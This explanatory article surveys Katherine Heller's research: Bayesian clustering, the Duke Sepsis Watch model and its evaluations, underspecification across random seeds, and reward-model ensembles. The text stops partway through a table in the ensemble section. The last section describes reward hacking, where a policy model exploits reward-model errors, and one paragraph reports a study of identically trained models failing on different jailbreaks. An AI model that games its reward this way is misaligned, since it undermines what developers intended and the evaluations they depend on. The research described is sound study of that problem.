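# Katherine Heller on underspecification, reward-model ensembles and responsible machine learning

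## Who is Katherine Heller, and how did her early work handle uncertainty?

Katherine Heller is a machine learning researcher at Google Research, where she works on responsible AI. Her publications cover Bayesian statistics, the early detection of sepsis in hospitals, how trained models fail after release, and fairness in medical AI. She earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and applied mathematics at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, a master's in computer science at Columbia University, and a PhD in machine learning at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London. She then held fellowships in engineering at the University of Cambridge and in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT, and taught statistics at Duke University before moving to Google.

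Her Google Research staff page, *Katherine Heller*, says that at Duke she developed a sepsis detection system now in use at the university's hospital. She did so as part of a team of statisticians, doctors, nurses and engineers. Joseph Futoma, then in Duke's statistics department, designed and programmed its central model, and Heller was the senior author of the paper that introduced it.

Suppose a hospital's engineers want a model that warns of an illness. They set aside a tenth of the patient records, train the model on the rest, and then score it on the tenth they kept back. This score is the model's held-out performance. It doesn't measure how well the model works on other kinds of data, because the held-back records come from the same hospital and the same years as the training records. If the laboratory changes its equipment, or another hospital buys the software, the model will be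 used on data unlike its training data. This difference is called a distribution shift.

Training also involves arbitrary choices, such as a neural network's starting weights and the order of the training records. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so changing it produces a somewhat different model from the same code and records. Engineers can use this variation by training several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and combining or comparing their outputs. Disagreement among the models is a sign that the data did not determine the answer.

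Heller began with Bayesian methods, which express uncertainty as probabilities. The statistician gives a probability to every possible value of an unknown quantity and revises those probabilities once the data are in. The revised probabilities form the posterior distribution, which is narrow if the data determine the quantity precisely and wide if they don't. Random seeds and ensembles became important in her work later, at Google, starting with the 2020 paper on underspecification.

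### Clustering with probabilities

Clustering means sorting unlabelled data into groups. The traditional hierarchical method starts with each point in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups until one holds everything, which produces a tree of merges. The user has to choose a measure of distance, and the method offers no principled way to decide where to cut the tree and therefore how many groups there are. In *Bayesian Hierarchical Clustering* (2005), Heller and her doctoral supervisor, Zoubin Ghahramani, kept the tree but replaced the distance with a probability.

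Their algorithm also starts with every point as its own cluster. For each possible merge it compares two hypotheses. Either a single distribution with unknown parameters generated all the points in the two clusters, or the points belong to separate clusters of the kind the trees already describe. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability $r$ that they form one cluster:

$$r = \frac{\pi\, p(D \mid H_1)}{\pi\, p(D \mid H_1) + (1-\pi)\, p(D_i \mid T_i)\, p(D_j \mid T_j)}$$

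Here $D_i$ and $D_j$ are the data in the two clusters, $T_i$ and $T_j$ are their trees, $D$ is the pooled data, $H_1$ is the one-cluster hypothesis and $\pi$ is its prior probability. The algorithm makes the merge with the highest $r$, computes $r$ for the new candidate merges, and repeats until one tree contains all the data. It then cuts the tree wherever $r$ is below one half, because separate clusters are the more probable explanation at those merges.

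Suppose two points have a prior merge probability of 0.5, and their joint likelihood is 0.06 as one cluster and 0.02 as separate clusters. Then $r$ = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75, so the algorithm keeps the merge. The denominator, 0.04, becomes the likelihood of the pair's tree, which the algorithm uses at the next level up. If a third point has a likelihood of 0.1 on its own, all three points have a likelihood of only 0.001 as one cluster, and the prior is again 0.5, then $r$ = 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.002) = 0.2. The tree still records this merge, but the algorithm cuts the tree there, which leaves the pair in one cluster and the third point in another.

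The prior $\pi$ comes from a Dirichlet process, a model called nonparametric because the number of clusters can grow with the data. Ghahramani and Heller's Bayesian Sets takes a few example items and ranks all others by how well they would complete the set. It makes a similar comparison between items belonging together and belonging apart. Heller's other nonparametric work includes models that let one item belong to several clusters.

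The method never undoes a merge, so an early mistake stays in the tree. The probability $r$ also depends on the user's assumption about what a cluster looks like. If the real clusters are long and curved but the user has assumed round ones, $r$ can be close to one or zero and still be badly wrong.

### A sepsis model that carries its doubts forward

Sepsis is a destructive bodily reaction to infection that can progress to organ failure and death. Its early signs resemble those of many other conditions. Duke's hospital already had an automatic alarm, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which compares a few measurements with their normal ranges, but nurses cancelled 63.4% of its alerts.

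Futoma, Hariharan and Heller (2017), in *Learning to Detect Sepsis with a Multitask Gaussian Process RNN Classifier*, tried to use far more of the patient's record. Their data covered 49,312 admissions over 18 months and included 34 vital signs and laboratory values, measured at irregular times. Over 99% of admissions had at least one reading of each vital sign, but some laboratory tests, such as ammonia, appeared in only 2 to 4%. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory of it, normally requires a value for every variable at every step. The common fix is to repeat the last reading, or to insert an average if there is none. The network's input then doesn't show which values were measured and which were guessed.

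A Gaussian process fills the gaps more carefully. It is a probability model over curves, and between measurements it supplies both a likely value and a range around it, which widens as the last measurement recedes. The *multitask* version handles all 34 curves at once. Its central assumption concerns how variable $m$ at time $t$ moves with variable $m'$ at time $t'$:

$$\mathrm{cov}\big(f_m(t), f_{m'}(t')\big) = K_{mm'}\, e^{-|t-t'|/l}$$

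The matrix $K$ records how strongly each pair of variables moves together, and $l$ sets how quickly a reading goes out of date. The model uses $K$ to estimate variables that doctors rarely order from ones that nurses measure often. As an invented example, suppose heart rate and lactate, a marker of failing circulation, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling, and their entry in $K$ is 0.6. If a patient's lactate has not been measured and a precise heart rate reading is 2, the model's estimate for lactate at that moment moves from 0 to 1.2, and its standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.8. At a time $l$ after the reading, the estimate is only 0.44 and the standard deviation is back to about 0.98.

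Once an hour the Gaussian process passes its values for all the variables to the recurrent network, which combines them with the patient's age, medical history and recent drugs and returns a probability of sepsis. Futoma and his co-authors did not simply pass on the best guess for each value. They trained both parts together to minimize the expected loss, which is the average penalty for wrong predictions over all the values the missing measurements might have had:

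$$\min_{w,\theta} \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{z_i \sim N(\mu_i, \Sigma_i;\, \theta)}\big[\, l(f(z_i; w),\, o_i)\, \big]$$

For patient $i$, $z_i$ stands for the hourly values, drawn from their posterior distribution, and $o_i$ for whether sepsis occurred. The network $f$ has weights $w$, the Gaussian process has parameters $\theta$, and $l$ is the penalty. The formula leaves out the age, history and drug inputs. The program can't compute the average exactly, so it averages over ten random draws. It adjusts $\theta$ along with $w$, so the Gaussian process fills gaps in whatever way best helps to predict sepsis.

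Averaging the network's predictions over draws can give a very different answer from using the mean value. Suppose a patient's unmeasured lactate is equally likely to be 1 or 5, and the network predicts a 10% risk for values below 4 and a 90% risk for values above. Given the mean, 3, it predicts 10%, but averaging its predictions for 1 and 5 gives 50%.

The benefit was smaller on real patients. The full model improved on the same network with crudely filled gaps by 4.3% in the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. Futoma and colleagues also ran a version that passed on only the mean values. The full model beat it most clearly between three and seven hours before sepsis, and the two performed about equally in the last few hours, when there was presumably less left to guess.

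In the main result, the model would raise about 0.5 false alarms for each true one when catching 85% of cases four hours ahead, compared with 2.5 for NEWS. This test was too easy because it compared patients about to develop sepsis with patients about to go home, who tend to look well. In *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation*, published the same year, Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) matched each septic patient with others at the same point of their stay. On this harder comparison, and a slightly larger dataset, the original model raised 2.2 false alarms per true one while catching 80% of cases, and NEWS raised 3.2. An improved version of the model raised 1.4.

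Part of the improvement came from giving the network a record of which tests doctors had ordered in the past hour. These orders are informative because doctors order many tests only when they suspect a problem. But a model that relies on them is partly detecting the doctors' suspicion, and a warning is less useful to a doctor who is already worried. An effective alarm will also change which tests doctors order, causing a distribution shift in the model's inputs.

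### How large was the advantage?

Three years later a larger Duke group, with Heller as one of 13 authors, published a fuller test in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, 2020). The group used 80% of 42,979 hospital admissions for training, 10% for tuning and 10% (4,297 admissions) for the final scoring. Their main measure was the C-statistic, or area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen septic case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-septic one. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For sepsis within the next four hours, the model scored 0.88. A random forest, a much simpler method that averages many decision trees, scored 0.836, and NEWS scored 0.619.

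A hospital cares more about how many patients it can catch with the alarms its staff can answer, and by that measure the model was only slightly better than the random forest. At three alarms an hour, the model caught 10.5 of the 17.9 daily sepsis cases early and the random forest caught 10.1, a difference of one patient every two and a half days. The C-statistic averages over every possible alarm threshold, including many that no ward would tolerate, and much of the model's lead evidently came from thresholds other than this one. Both methods did far better than NEWS, which caught 3.03. But three alarms an hour is 72 a day, so only about 15% of the model's alarms were right.

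Bedoya and colleagues then scored the model on 39,786 emergency department visits from March to August 2018, more than two years after the training data ended. All methods faced a distribution shift, but the model again performed best, and its C-statistic rose. The authors attributed the rise to the difference in patients. Only 6.4% of the emergency department patients had sepsis, against 19% of the admitted patients, and it is easier to rank a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle than above someone ill enough to be admitted.

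### Sepsis Watch

The model went live in Duke University Hospital's emergency department on 5 November 2018, under the name Sepsis Watch. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, by Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, again including Heller, describes the launch. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team carried a tablet that listed patients who already met the criteria for sepsis or whom the model rated as high risk. The nurse telephoned the emergency doctor about each of them, and patients entered the treatment list only after the doctor confirmed the diagnosis. The team estimated the staff time at about 8,000 hours. Most of the paper is about training, trust and who calls whom.

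The first live version ran the recurrent network without the Gaussian process. Sendak and colleagues say that this reduced performance only a little and call it a practical trade-off against engineering effort, but they give no figures. Bedoya's team, which included many of the same people, had thought the Gaussian process was probably why the model outperformed other methods. These claims can both be true if the model's lead was small on the measures that mattered, as the alarm figures suggest. Because the live version left out the Gaussian process, its success at the bedside is not evidence that the careful treatment of uncertainty made the model useful.

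Duke extended Sepsis Watch to two community hospitals in 2019 and licensed it to a company, Cohere Med. The first test outside Duke's own system came much later. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran the model on past records of 205,005 visits by 101,584 patients to four emergency departments in 2020 and 2021. The departments belonged to Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Heller was not an author, and three of the authors worked for Cohere Med. Their preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives the results for each site. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of sepsis cases that the model detects.

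| Emergency department | Visits | C-statistic | Recall at 20% precision | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 121,131 | 0.919 | 76.2% | 4.1 hours |
| Barberton | 48,244 | 0.906 | 70.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Green (standalone) | 22,893 | 0.960 | 27.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Wadsworth (standalone) | 12,737 | 0.928 | 61.2% | 3.6 hours |

This is a good result, because many medical models lose accuracy when they move to a new hospital, and this one was tested in a different state several years later, with a pandemic in between. Valan and colleagues also found similar performance for Black and White patients. They conclude that performance varied little between sites, which is true of the C-statistic but hardly of recall. The Green department had the best C-statistic of the four and by far the worst recall. With one alarm in five correct, the model missed nearly three quarters of the sepsis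 cases there. Across the whole system, only 3.4% of visits involved sepsis. When a condition is this uncommon, a model can rank most pairs of patients correctly and still raise many more false alarms than true ones.

The study was retrospective, so it sent no alarms to nurses in Ohio and changed no patient's treatment. The preprint describes the model only as a recurrent neural network, so it is unclear whether the model used the Gaussian process.

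### Did it save lives?

In 2017 Futoma, Hariharan and Heller wrote that the hospital would soon deploy their model as part of a randomized trial. No such trial appears to have taken place. Sendak's team considered several ways to randomize but chose instead to compare patients before and after the launch. They decided against randomizing because the small group of specially trained nurses would have carried their new habits over to the comparison patients, and because the project was a single-site pilot run by the hospital's operations staff.

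That study ran from November 2018 to July 2019, according to BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, which has the same title, lists it as completed, with 32,003 patients in a single group and no control arm. The main outcome was whether patients received the recommended bundle of tests and antibiotics on time, and the secondary outcomes included deaths in hospital. Mark Sendak, the Duke physician who led the account of the launch, told the AI newsletter The Batch, in *Prognosis*, that response times had improved significantly and that the team would publish soon. The results do not seem to have been published in a journal.

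Some figures come from less formal sources. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* says that compliance with the three-hour treatment bundle doubled after the launch. Its estimate of eight lives saved a month was a projection from old records. In 2023 HIMSS, a health technology association, published a promotional case study, *Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis*, which says that sepsis mortality at Duke's three hospitals fell from 8% to 5.5%, a drop of 31%. The case study does not give the dates it compares, has no control group, and credits much of the success to HIMSS's own rating scheme for hospital records.

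A fall of that size could reflect lives saved, but it could also reflect a change in which patients were counted. Duke's definition of sepsis requires a blood culture order, so if the alarms led staff to order more cultures, more patients with mild illness would have met the definition. For example, eight deaths among 100 patients is a rate of 8%. If 45 milder cases were added and all of them survived, the same eight deaths would give a rate of 5.5%. Nobody has shown that this happened at Duke, but the published figures cannot rule it out.

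The doubling of bundle compliance is more believable as an effect of the programme, because the nurses were following up those treatments by telephone. It is unknown how much the model contributed and how much a trained nurse with a list, a telephone and a simpler score would have achieved. Sendak and his co-authors proposed using the pilot to recruit hospitals for a larger trial that would randomize whole sites, which could have separated the model's contribution from the nurses'. There is no sign that the trial has begun.

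## Why do models that pass the same test behave differently in use?

Duke installed one trained model as Sepsis Watch. A copy trained with another random seed would probably have had almost the same C-statistic on held-out data, so the test would have given the hospital little reason to prefer either. At Google, D'Amour, Heller and a large group of colleagues argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that the choice between such models often matters, and that this is a key reason why models fail after passing their tests. Heller is a joint first author of the paper, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the final version in 2022.

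### One score, many models

The paper uses the word *pipeline* for the full procedure of training and validating a model. Let $P$ be the distribution the training data come from, and $R_P(f)$ the expected error of a model $f$ on new data from $P$. The near-equivalent models are those whose error is within some negligible margin $\varepsilon$ of the best available:

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

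Here $\mathcal{F}$ contains every model the pipeline could return. The pipeline is underspecified if the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ differ in a way that matters in use, for example by making different errors on data from another distribution. Held-out performance cannot be used to distinguish them, because it is the same for all members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ by definition. Training returns one of them, and which one may depend on the seed.

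Researchers already knew that models can fail in use because their training data reward the wrong feature. Suppose nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass. A classifier that relies on the grass will do better on held-out photographs than one that relies only on the animal's shape, so training favours the grass, and the classifier fails on a cow on a beach. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure.

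Now suppose that grass and shape predict the label equally well in the training photographs. Some seeds will produce a classifier that relies on shape, and others will produce one that relies on grass. All the classifiers get the same held-out score, but those that rely on grass fail on the beach. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a summary for a wider audience, says that behaviour can vary between training runs even after engineers have dealt with the known problems in their data.

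Identically trained models should fail in similar ways if the data reward the wrong feature, but in different ways if the pipeline is underspecified. Fixing the first problem, a structural failure, requires different data or accepting lower held-out performance. If the pipeline is underspecified, $\mathcal{F}^*$ may already contain a well-behaved model, which engineers could use without losing held-out performance if they knew how to find it.

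### An epidemic with two futures

The paper's simplest example has no neural network in it. A standard model of an epidemic divides a population of $N$ people into $S$ who can still catch the disease, $I$ who are infectious, and the rest, who have recovered. The number of infectious people changes according to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate per day and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. At the start almost everybody is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow as $e^{(\beta - 1/D)t}$. Early case counts therefore fix the difference $\beta - 1/D$ and say almost nothing about $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

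Take a transmission rate of 0.5 with 5 infectious days, and a rate of 0.4 with 10 infectious days. Both give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and both predict that infections will multiply about 400-fold in the first 20 days. The peak depends on the product $\beta D$, which is 2.5 in one case and 4 in the other. The largest share of the population infectious at one time is

$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

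which comes to about 23% and 40%. A hospital planning its beds would care a great deal about the difference, and the early data give it no help. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to simulated early counts, the forecast peak depended on the values from which the fitting program started.

More early counts would hardly help either. Outside knowledge would help, such as a clinical study of how long patients remain infectious, because $D$ and the growth rate together determine $\beta$.

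### Retraining with another seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same ambiguity in real pipelines by retraining a model several times, usually changing only the random seed. They confirmed that the copies had nearly equal held-out performance, then ran stress tests to see whether they behaved differently. A *stratified* test scores the models separately on subgroups of the data, such as patients with different skin types. A *shifted* test uses data from a different distribution, such as blurred photographs. A *contrastive* test changes one detail of an input and measures how much the output changes.

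This protocol can reveal underspecification but cannot rule it out. A handful of seeds covers only a small part of $\mathcal{F}^*$, so the copies may agree with one another even if other models with the same held-out score would behave quite differently.

The clearest result came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 on heavily pixelated versions. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one pair of copies in seven would differ by five points or more on pixelated images, despite scoring almost the same on the standard test.

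Two cases came from medical imaging. Ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs performed similarly on the camera types used for their training images, but their results varied more on a camera type not used in training. Ten models that classify skin conditions had similar overall accuracy, but the gaps between them looked wider for some skin types.

The skin result is weak. A subgroup has fewer images than the whole test set, so scores on it will vary more between models even if nothing is wrong. The researchers checked this with a permutation test, which repeatedly reshuffles the group labels to see how often chance alone produces a spread at least as large as the real one. This happened in 3% of reshuffles for one skin type (p = 0.03) and 29% for another. Even with only two independent tests, chance would give at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 6% of the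 time. It is reasonable to suspect that identically trained skin models differ in how well they serve different patients, but the evidence from these ten models is too weak to establish it.

For language, the team used BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version with twenty random seeds, producing 100 predictors of how similar two sentences are in meaning. The stress test compared a sentence about a worker, such as a nurse, with otherwise identical sentences about a man and a woman. The researchers measured how closely each predictor's preference for the man or the woman followed the real proportions of men and women in each occupation. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Squaring these gives the share of variation in preferences that occupational statistics account for, which was 9% for one predictor and 49% for another. Nobody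 had chosen either level of stereotyping, and scores on the similarity benchmark did not reveal it.

The case closest to Sepsis Watch concerned acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, which the models predicted from hospital records. The copies differed in the type of recurrent network as well as the seed. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times of day and, in a separate test, removed laboratory results that do not bear directly on the kidneys. Neither change affects the patient's body, so a model that has learned physiology should give nearly the same predictions. The predictions shifted more in some models than in others, and for some patients a warning appeared or vanished in one model but not in another. Duke's improved sepsis model similarly drew on the pattern of doctors' orders, and an ordinary held-out test would not show how much any particular copy depended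 on it.

Arbitrary choices other than the seed can matter too. Neighbouring genetic variants tend to be inherited together, so a geneticist building a risk score can use any one of them to represent the group. In the paper's genomics case, scores built from different representatives performed about equally in people of British ancestry, but their performance varied more in other people. These were linear models, which suggests that deep learning isn't the only cause of the problem.

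### Two hundred opinions about one patient

Heller also co-wrote an earlier study that found wide disagreement between models without any shift in the data. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 recurrent networks, differing only in their random seed, to predict whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. On the test set, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.862, with a standard deviation of 0.003, so anyone choosing by that score could have picked any of them.

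For some patients, the 200 models gave very different estimates of the risk of death. In an extreme case, the lowest and highest estimates were 57.5 percentage points apart, though most patients' predictions varied much less. The researchers set each model's alarm threshold to catch 70% of deaths, and for some patients, some models raised the alarm while others did not. A hospital that installs one model sees only that model's prediction, so it cannot know when another seed would have reversed the decision.

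Dusenberry and colleagues also found that models that did better for men tended to do worse for women, with a correlation of −0.44 across the 200 models. This may be partly arithmetic, because the overall score hardly varied, so a gain for one group had to come with a loss for the other. Either way, changing the seed can change which patients a model makes mistakes on, even when its overall score stays the same.

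### How much of the variation is noise?

Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, has given the best reason to doubt that seeds matter much. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), he trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, another standard set of photographs. The average accuracy was 94.42%, but some runs exceeded 95%. He then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so they had been lucky with particular images and were not better models.

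His explanation is that the runs make nearly independent errors. Imagine a test of 10,000 images on which every run gets 9,000 right and effectively tosses a coin on the other 1,000. Accuracy will vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.16 points, although no run is any better than another. To find the genuine variation, Jordan subtracts this coin-tossing from the total:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_i)\right)$$

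The first term in the bracket is the variance between runs in the error rate on the whole test set $S$ of $n$ images, and the sum adds the variance on each image alone. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the standard deviation from 0.15 points to 0.033.

This is compatible with the underspecification argument, which is that models can perform equally well on ordinary test data but differently on other data. Jordan tested that too, by training 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and estimating the genuine variation between them on five sets of images.

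| Test images | Relation to the training data | Genuine standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Same source | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Built to match | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | Shifted | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | Shifted | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Shifted | 0.257 |

D'Amour and colleagues described this same pattern, and here it comes from a researcher whose main result is that seeds usually make little difference. It also strengthens their ImageNet case. On 50,000 images, independent errors cannot produce a standard deviation above 0.22 points, so the 2.4 points on pixelated images must come almost entirely from real differences between the models. Much of the 0.1 on ordinary images is probably noise.

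Jordan's figures do make the problem look smaller. His largest is about a tenth of the variation on pixelated images, and a quarter of a point of accuracy will rarely decide whether a product is safe. How much the seed matters depends heavily on the stress test, and a paper written to demonstrate a problem will naturally feature tests that show it. The objection is strongest for small subgroups, such as the skin types, because with 100 images, independent errors alone can give a standard deviation of up to five points in accuracy.

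### Does it persist in large language models?

The models in the 2020 paper are small and old by today's standards. Researchers have since repeated the exercise with language models, but most of these are also small because pretraining is expensive.

In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was steady across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size, both of which had sudden jumps in training error. Individual answers were much less steady. Agreement between runs on multiple-choice questions settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four equally popular answers, this means two runs would give the same answer about five times in eight. Jordan's independent errors could account for much of the disagreement, so it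 is weak evidence that the runs had learned different things.

Van der Wal and colleagues also measured gender bias, which varied widely. They doubted that the models really differed so much, and suspected that the bias benchmarks were unreliable because they were small and contained poor questions. The same doubt applies to some extent to the BERT result, since a correlation computed over a limited list of occupations is also noisy. But a range from 0.3 to 0.7 is wide, and D'Amour and colleagues found that the pretraining seed had a significant effect, which would be odd if the differences were only measurement error.

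Chang, Kuo and colleagues provided stronger evidence in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026). They gave 150 one-billion-parameter models the same safety training and found that a model's pretraining run affected which harmful prompts it failed to refuse far more than its pretraining data did. A safety evaluation of one model is therefore a poor guide to where another model trained with the same recipe will fail.

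Some evidence suggests that differences between training runs shrink with scale. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-word probabilities differed between models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions converged early in training, then diverged, and only the larger models converged again later. Convergence was faster and more reliable for frequent words than for rare ones. If this pattern holds at larger sizes, big models will be nearly interchangeable on common text and will differ most on unusual inputs, where test sets have the fewest examples.

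*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from testing whether training on synthetic data before ordinary pretraining improves a three-billion-parameter language model. Across three seeds, the effect on every category of downstream task kept the same direction, while the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Three seeds are few, but the result suggests that large effects survive a change of seed and small ones may not.

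Fine-tuning can be even noisier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter model's scores varied between seeds by roughly twice the benchmark's sampling error, and by more than they did with any change of data or recipe the researchers had tried. Independent errors cannot explain this spread, because they never produce one larger than the sampling error. The copies had different benchmark scores, so an engineer could keep the best one, and this is therefore not strictly underspecification. But many published comparisons that ran each training recipe only once may have measured differences between seeds rather than between recipes.

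So language models also show seed-dependent behaviour, at least up to the sizes that researchers can afford to train repeatedly. It is much less certain whether the effect is large in the biggest commercial models. Testing that directly would mean pretraining such a model several times.

### What can engineers do about it?

D'Amour and colleagues recommended that engineers write down what a model must do in its application, beyond scoring well, and build stress tests for those requirements. They also proposed using outside knowledge in training, so that the pipeline is more likely to select the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ that behave as intended. This can work well if someone knows the missing quantity, as in the epidemic example. It is harder for a hospital model, because the designers would have to know which patterns will hold elsewhere. Heller's later causal work on fairness addresses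 that question.

Jordan's results show that choosing the best of several copies of a model achieves almost nothing on ordinary test data. There are real differences between copies on shifted data, but a copy that does well on one shift is seldom better on another. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch explained 14% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketches, and about 0.1% of the variation on ObjectNet, which has photographs of objects in unusual positions. Engineers therefore need stress tests that match the conditions the model will meet, which are often unknown in advance.

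Averaging the copies doesn't solve the problem either. In the paper's appendix, the average of up to 50 ImageNet models never beat the best single model on pixelated images. Showing users the disagreement may be more valuable than averaging it away, and there has been some progress in doing so with fewer parameters. Dusenberry and colleagues built a single network with a probability distribution over the part that encodes the patient's record, and drew 200 versions of the network at prediction time. For the patients they plotted, its spread of predictions resembled that of the 200 separate networks. It had 7.2 million parameters, compared with about 1.2 billion for the whole ensemble.

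Research practice has changed slowly. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a 2022 survey of 85 papers on language processing. More than half of them used seeds in potentially risky ways, including 24 that relied on a single fixed seed. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), comparisons across several seeds remain rare for large models because even fine-tuning them is expensive. Public collections such as PolyPythias let researchers study the problem without paying for training, but a company still has to retrain its own model to learn how much the model's behaviour depends on the seed.

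Disagreement between copies also reveals only some of their mistakes. If relying on the wrong feature improves performance on the training data, all the copies may confidently make the same mistake. This weakness matters for reward models, which are used to tune language models and are themselves underspecified.

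## Can several reward models together prevent reward hacking?

Developers often tune a language model, called the policy model, to earn high scores from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score answers. The policy model may learn to exploit errors in the reward instead of doing what its developers wanted, a problem called reward hacking. If reward models trained with different random seeds make different errors, an ensemble of them should be harder to exploit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Helping or Herding?*. Heller is one of the paper's twelve authors but not one of its four core contributors.

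### From preferences to a score

People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model links these choices to scores:

$$p(y_1 \prec y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_2) - r(x, y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for $y_2$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

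There are two common ways to use the result. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy model writes $n$ answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. The policy model itself doesn't change. Reinforcement learning does change it, by adjusting its weights to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{sft}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy model and $\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}$ is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving. Best-of-64 sampling can move the output distribution by at most $\ln 64 - 63/64$, or about 3.2, on this scale. Reinforcement learning usually goes much further.

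Both methods move the policy towards answers that the reward model wasn't trained on. The human comparisons cover a fixed set of answers, often written by another language model. Tuning then makes high-scoring answers more common, including any kind that the reward model overrates, however rare that kind was in the comparisons. This shifts the distribution of answers towards the reward model's mistakes. The KL penalty limits the size of the shift, but it applies regardless of where the mistakes are, so it holds back good changes as well as bad ones.

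### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text used to train each copy. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news without factual errors.

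The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points on the Reddit and assistant tasks. Their scores diverged when the researchers used them to choose answers. When one of the largest models chose from 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its picks 2.21 points above an average summary. Models from the same pretraining run scored those picks 1.96 points above average, and models from other pretraining runs scored them only 1.68 points above. Comparison with models from the same pretraining run therefore revealed less than half as much overestimation as comparison with models from other runs.

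The models also made different choices. Given 16 summaries, two of the largest models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they didn't. Reinforcement learning reduced agreement further, especially when the penalty $\lambda$ was small. This is another case of underspecification, in which the developers' own tuning creates the unfamiliar data that reveals it.

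### Combining the scores

The simplest ensemble takes the mean of its members' scores. More cautious rules use the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers an answer's score when the members disagree about it.

These cautious rules work only if the models' scores share a common baseline. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without affecting its training. Suppose three models have added 0, 10 and 20, and their scores otherwise differ only slightly. The minimum will then always be the first model's score and the median always the second's, so each rule uses only one model. The mean still ranks the answers properly, because the constants raise every answer's mean by the same amount. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small training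 penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure reward models' uncertainty, calls this step crucial and often overlooked by practitioners.

As an invented example, suppose five models with their constants fixed score three answers to one question.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
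|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
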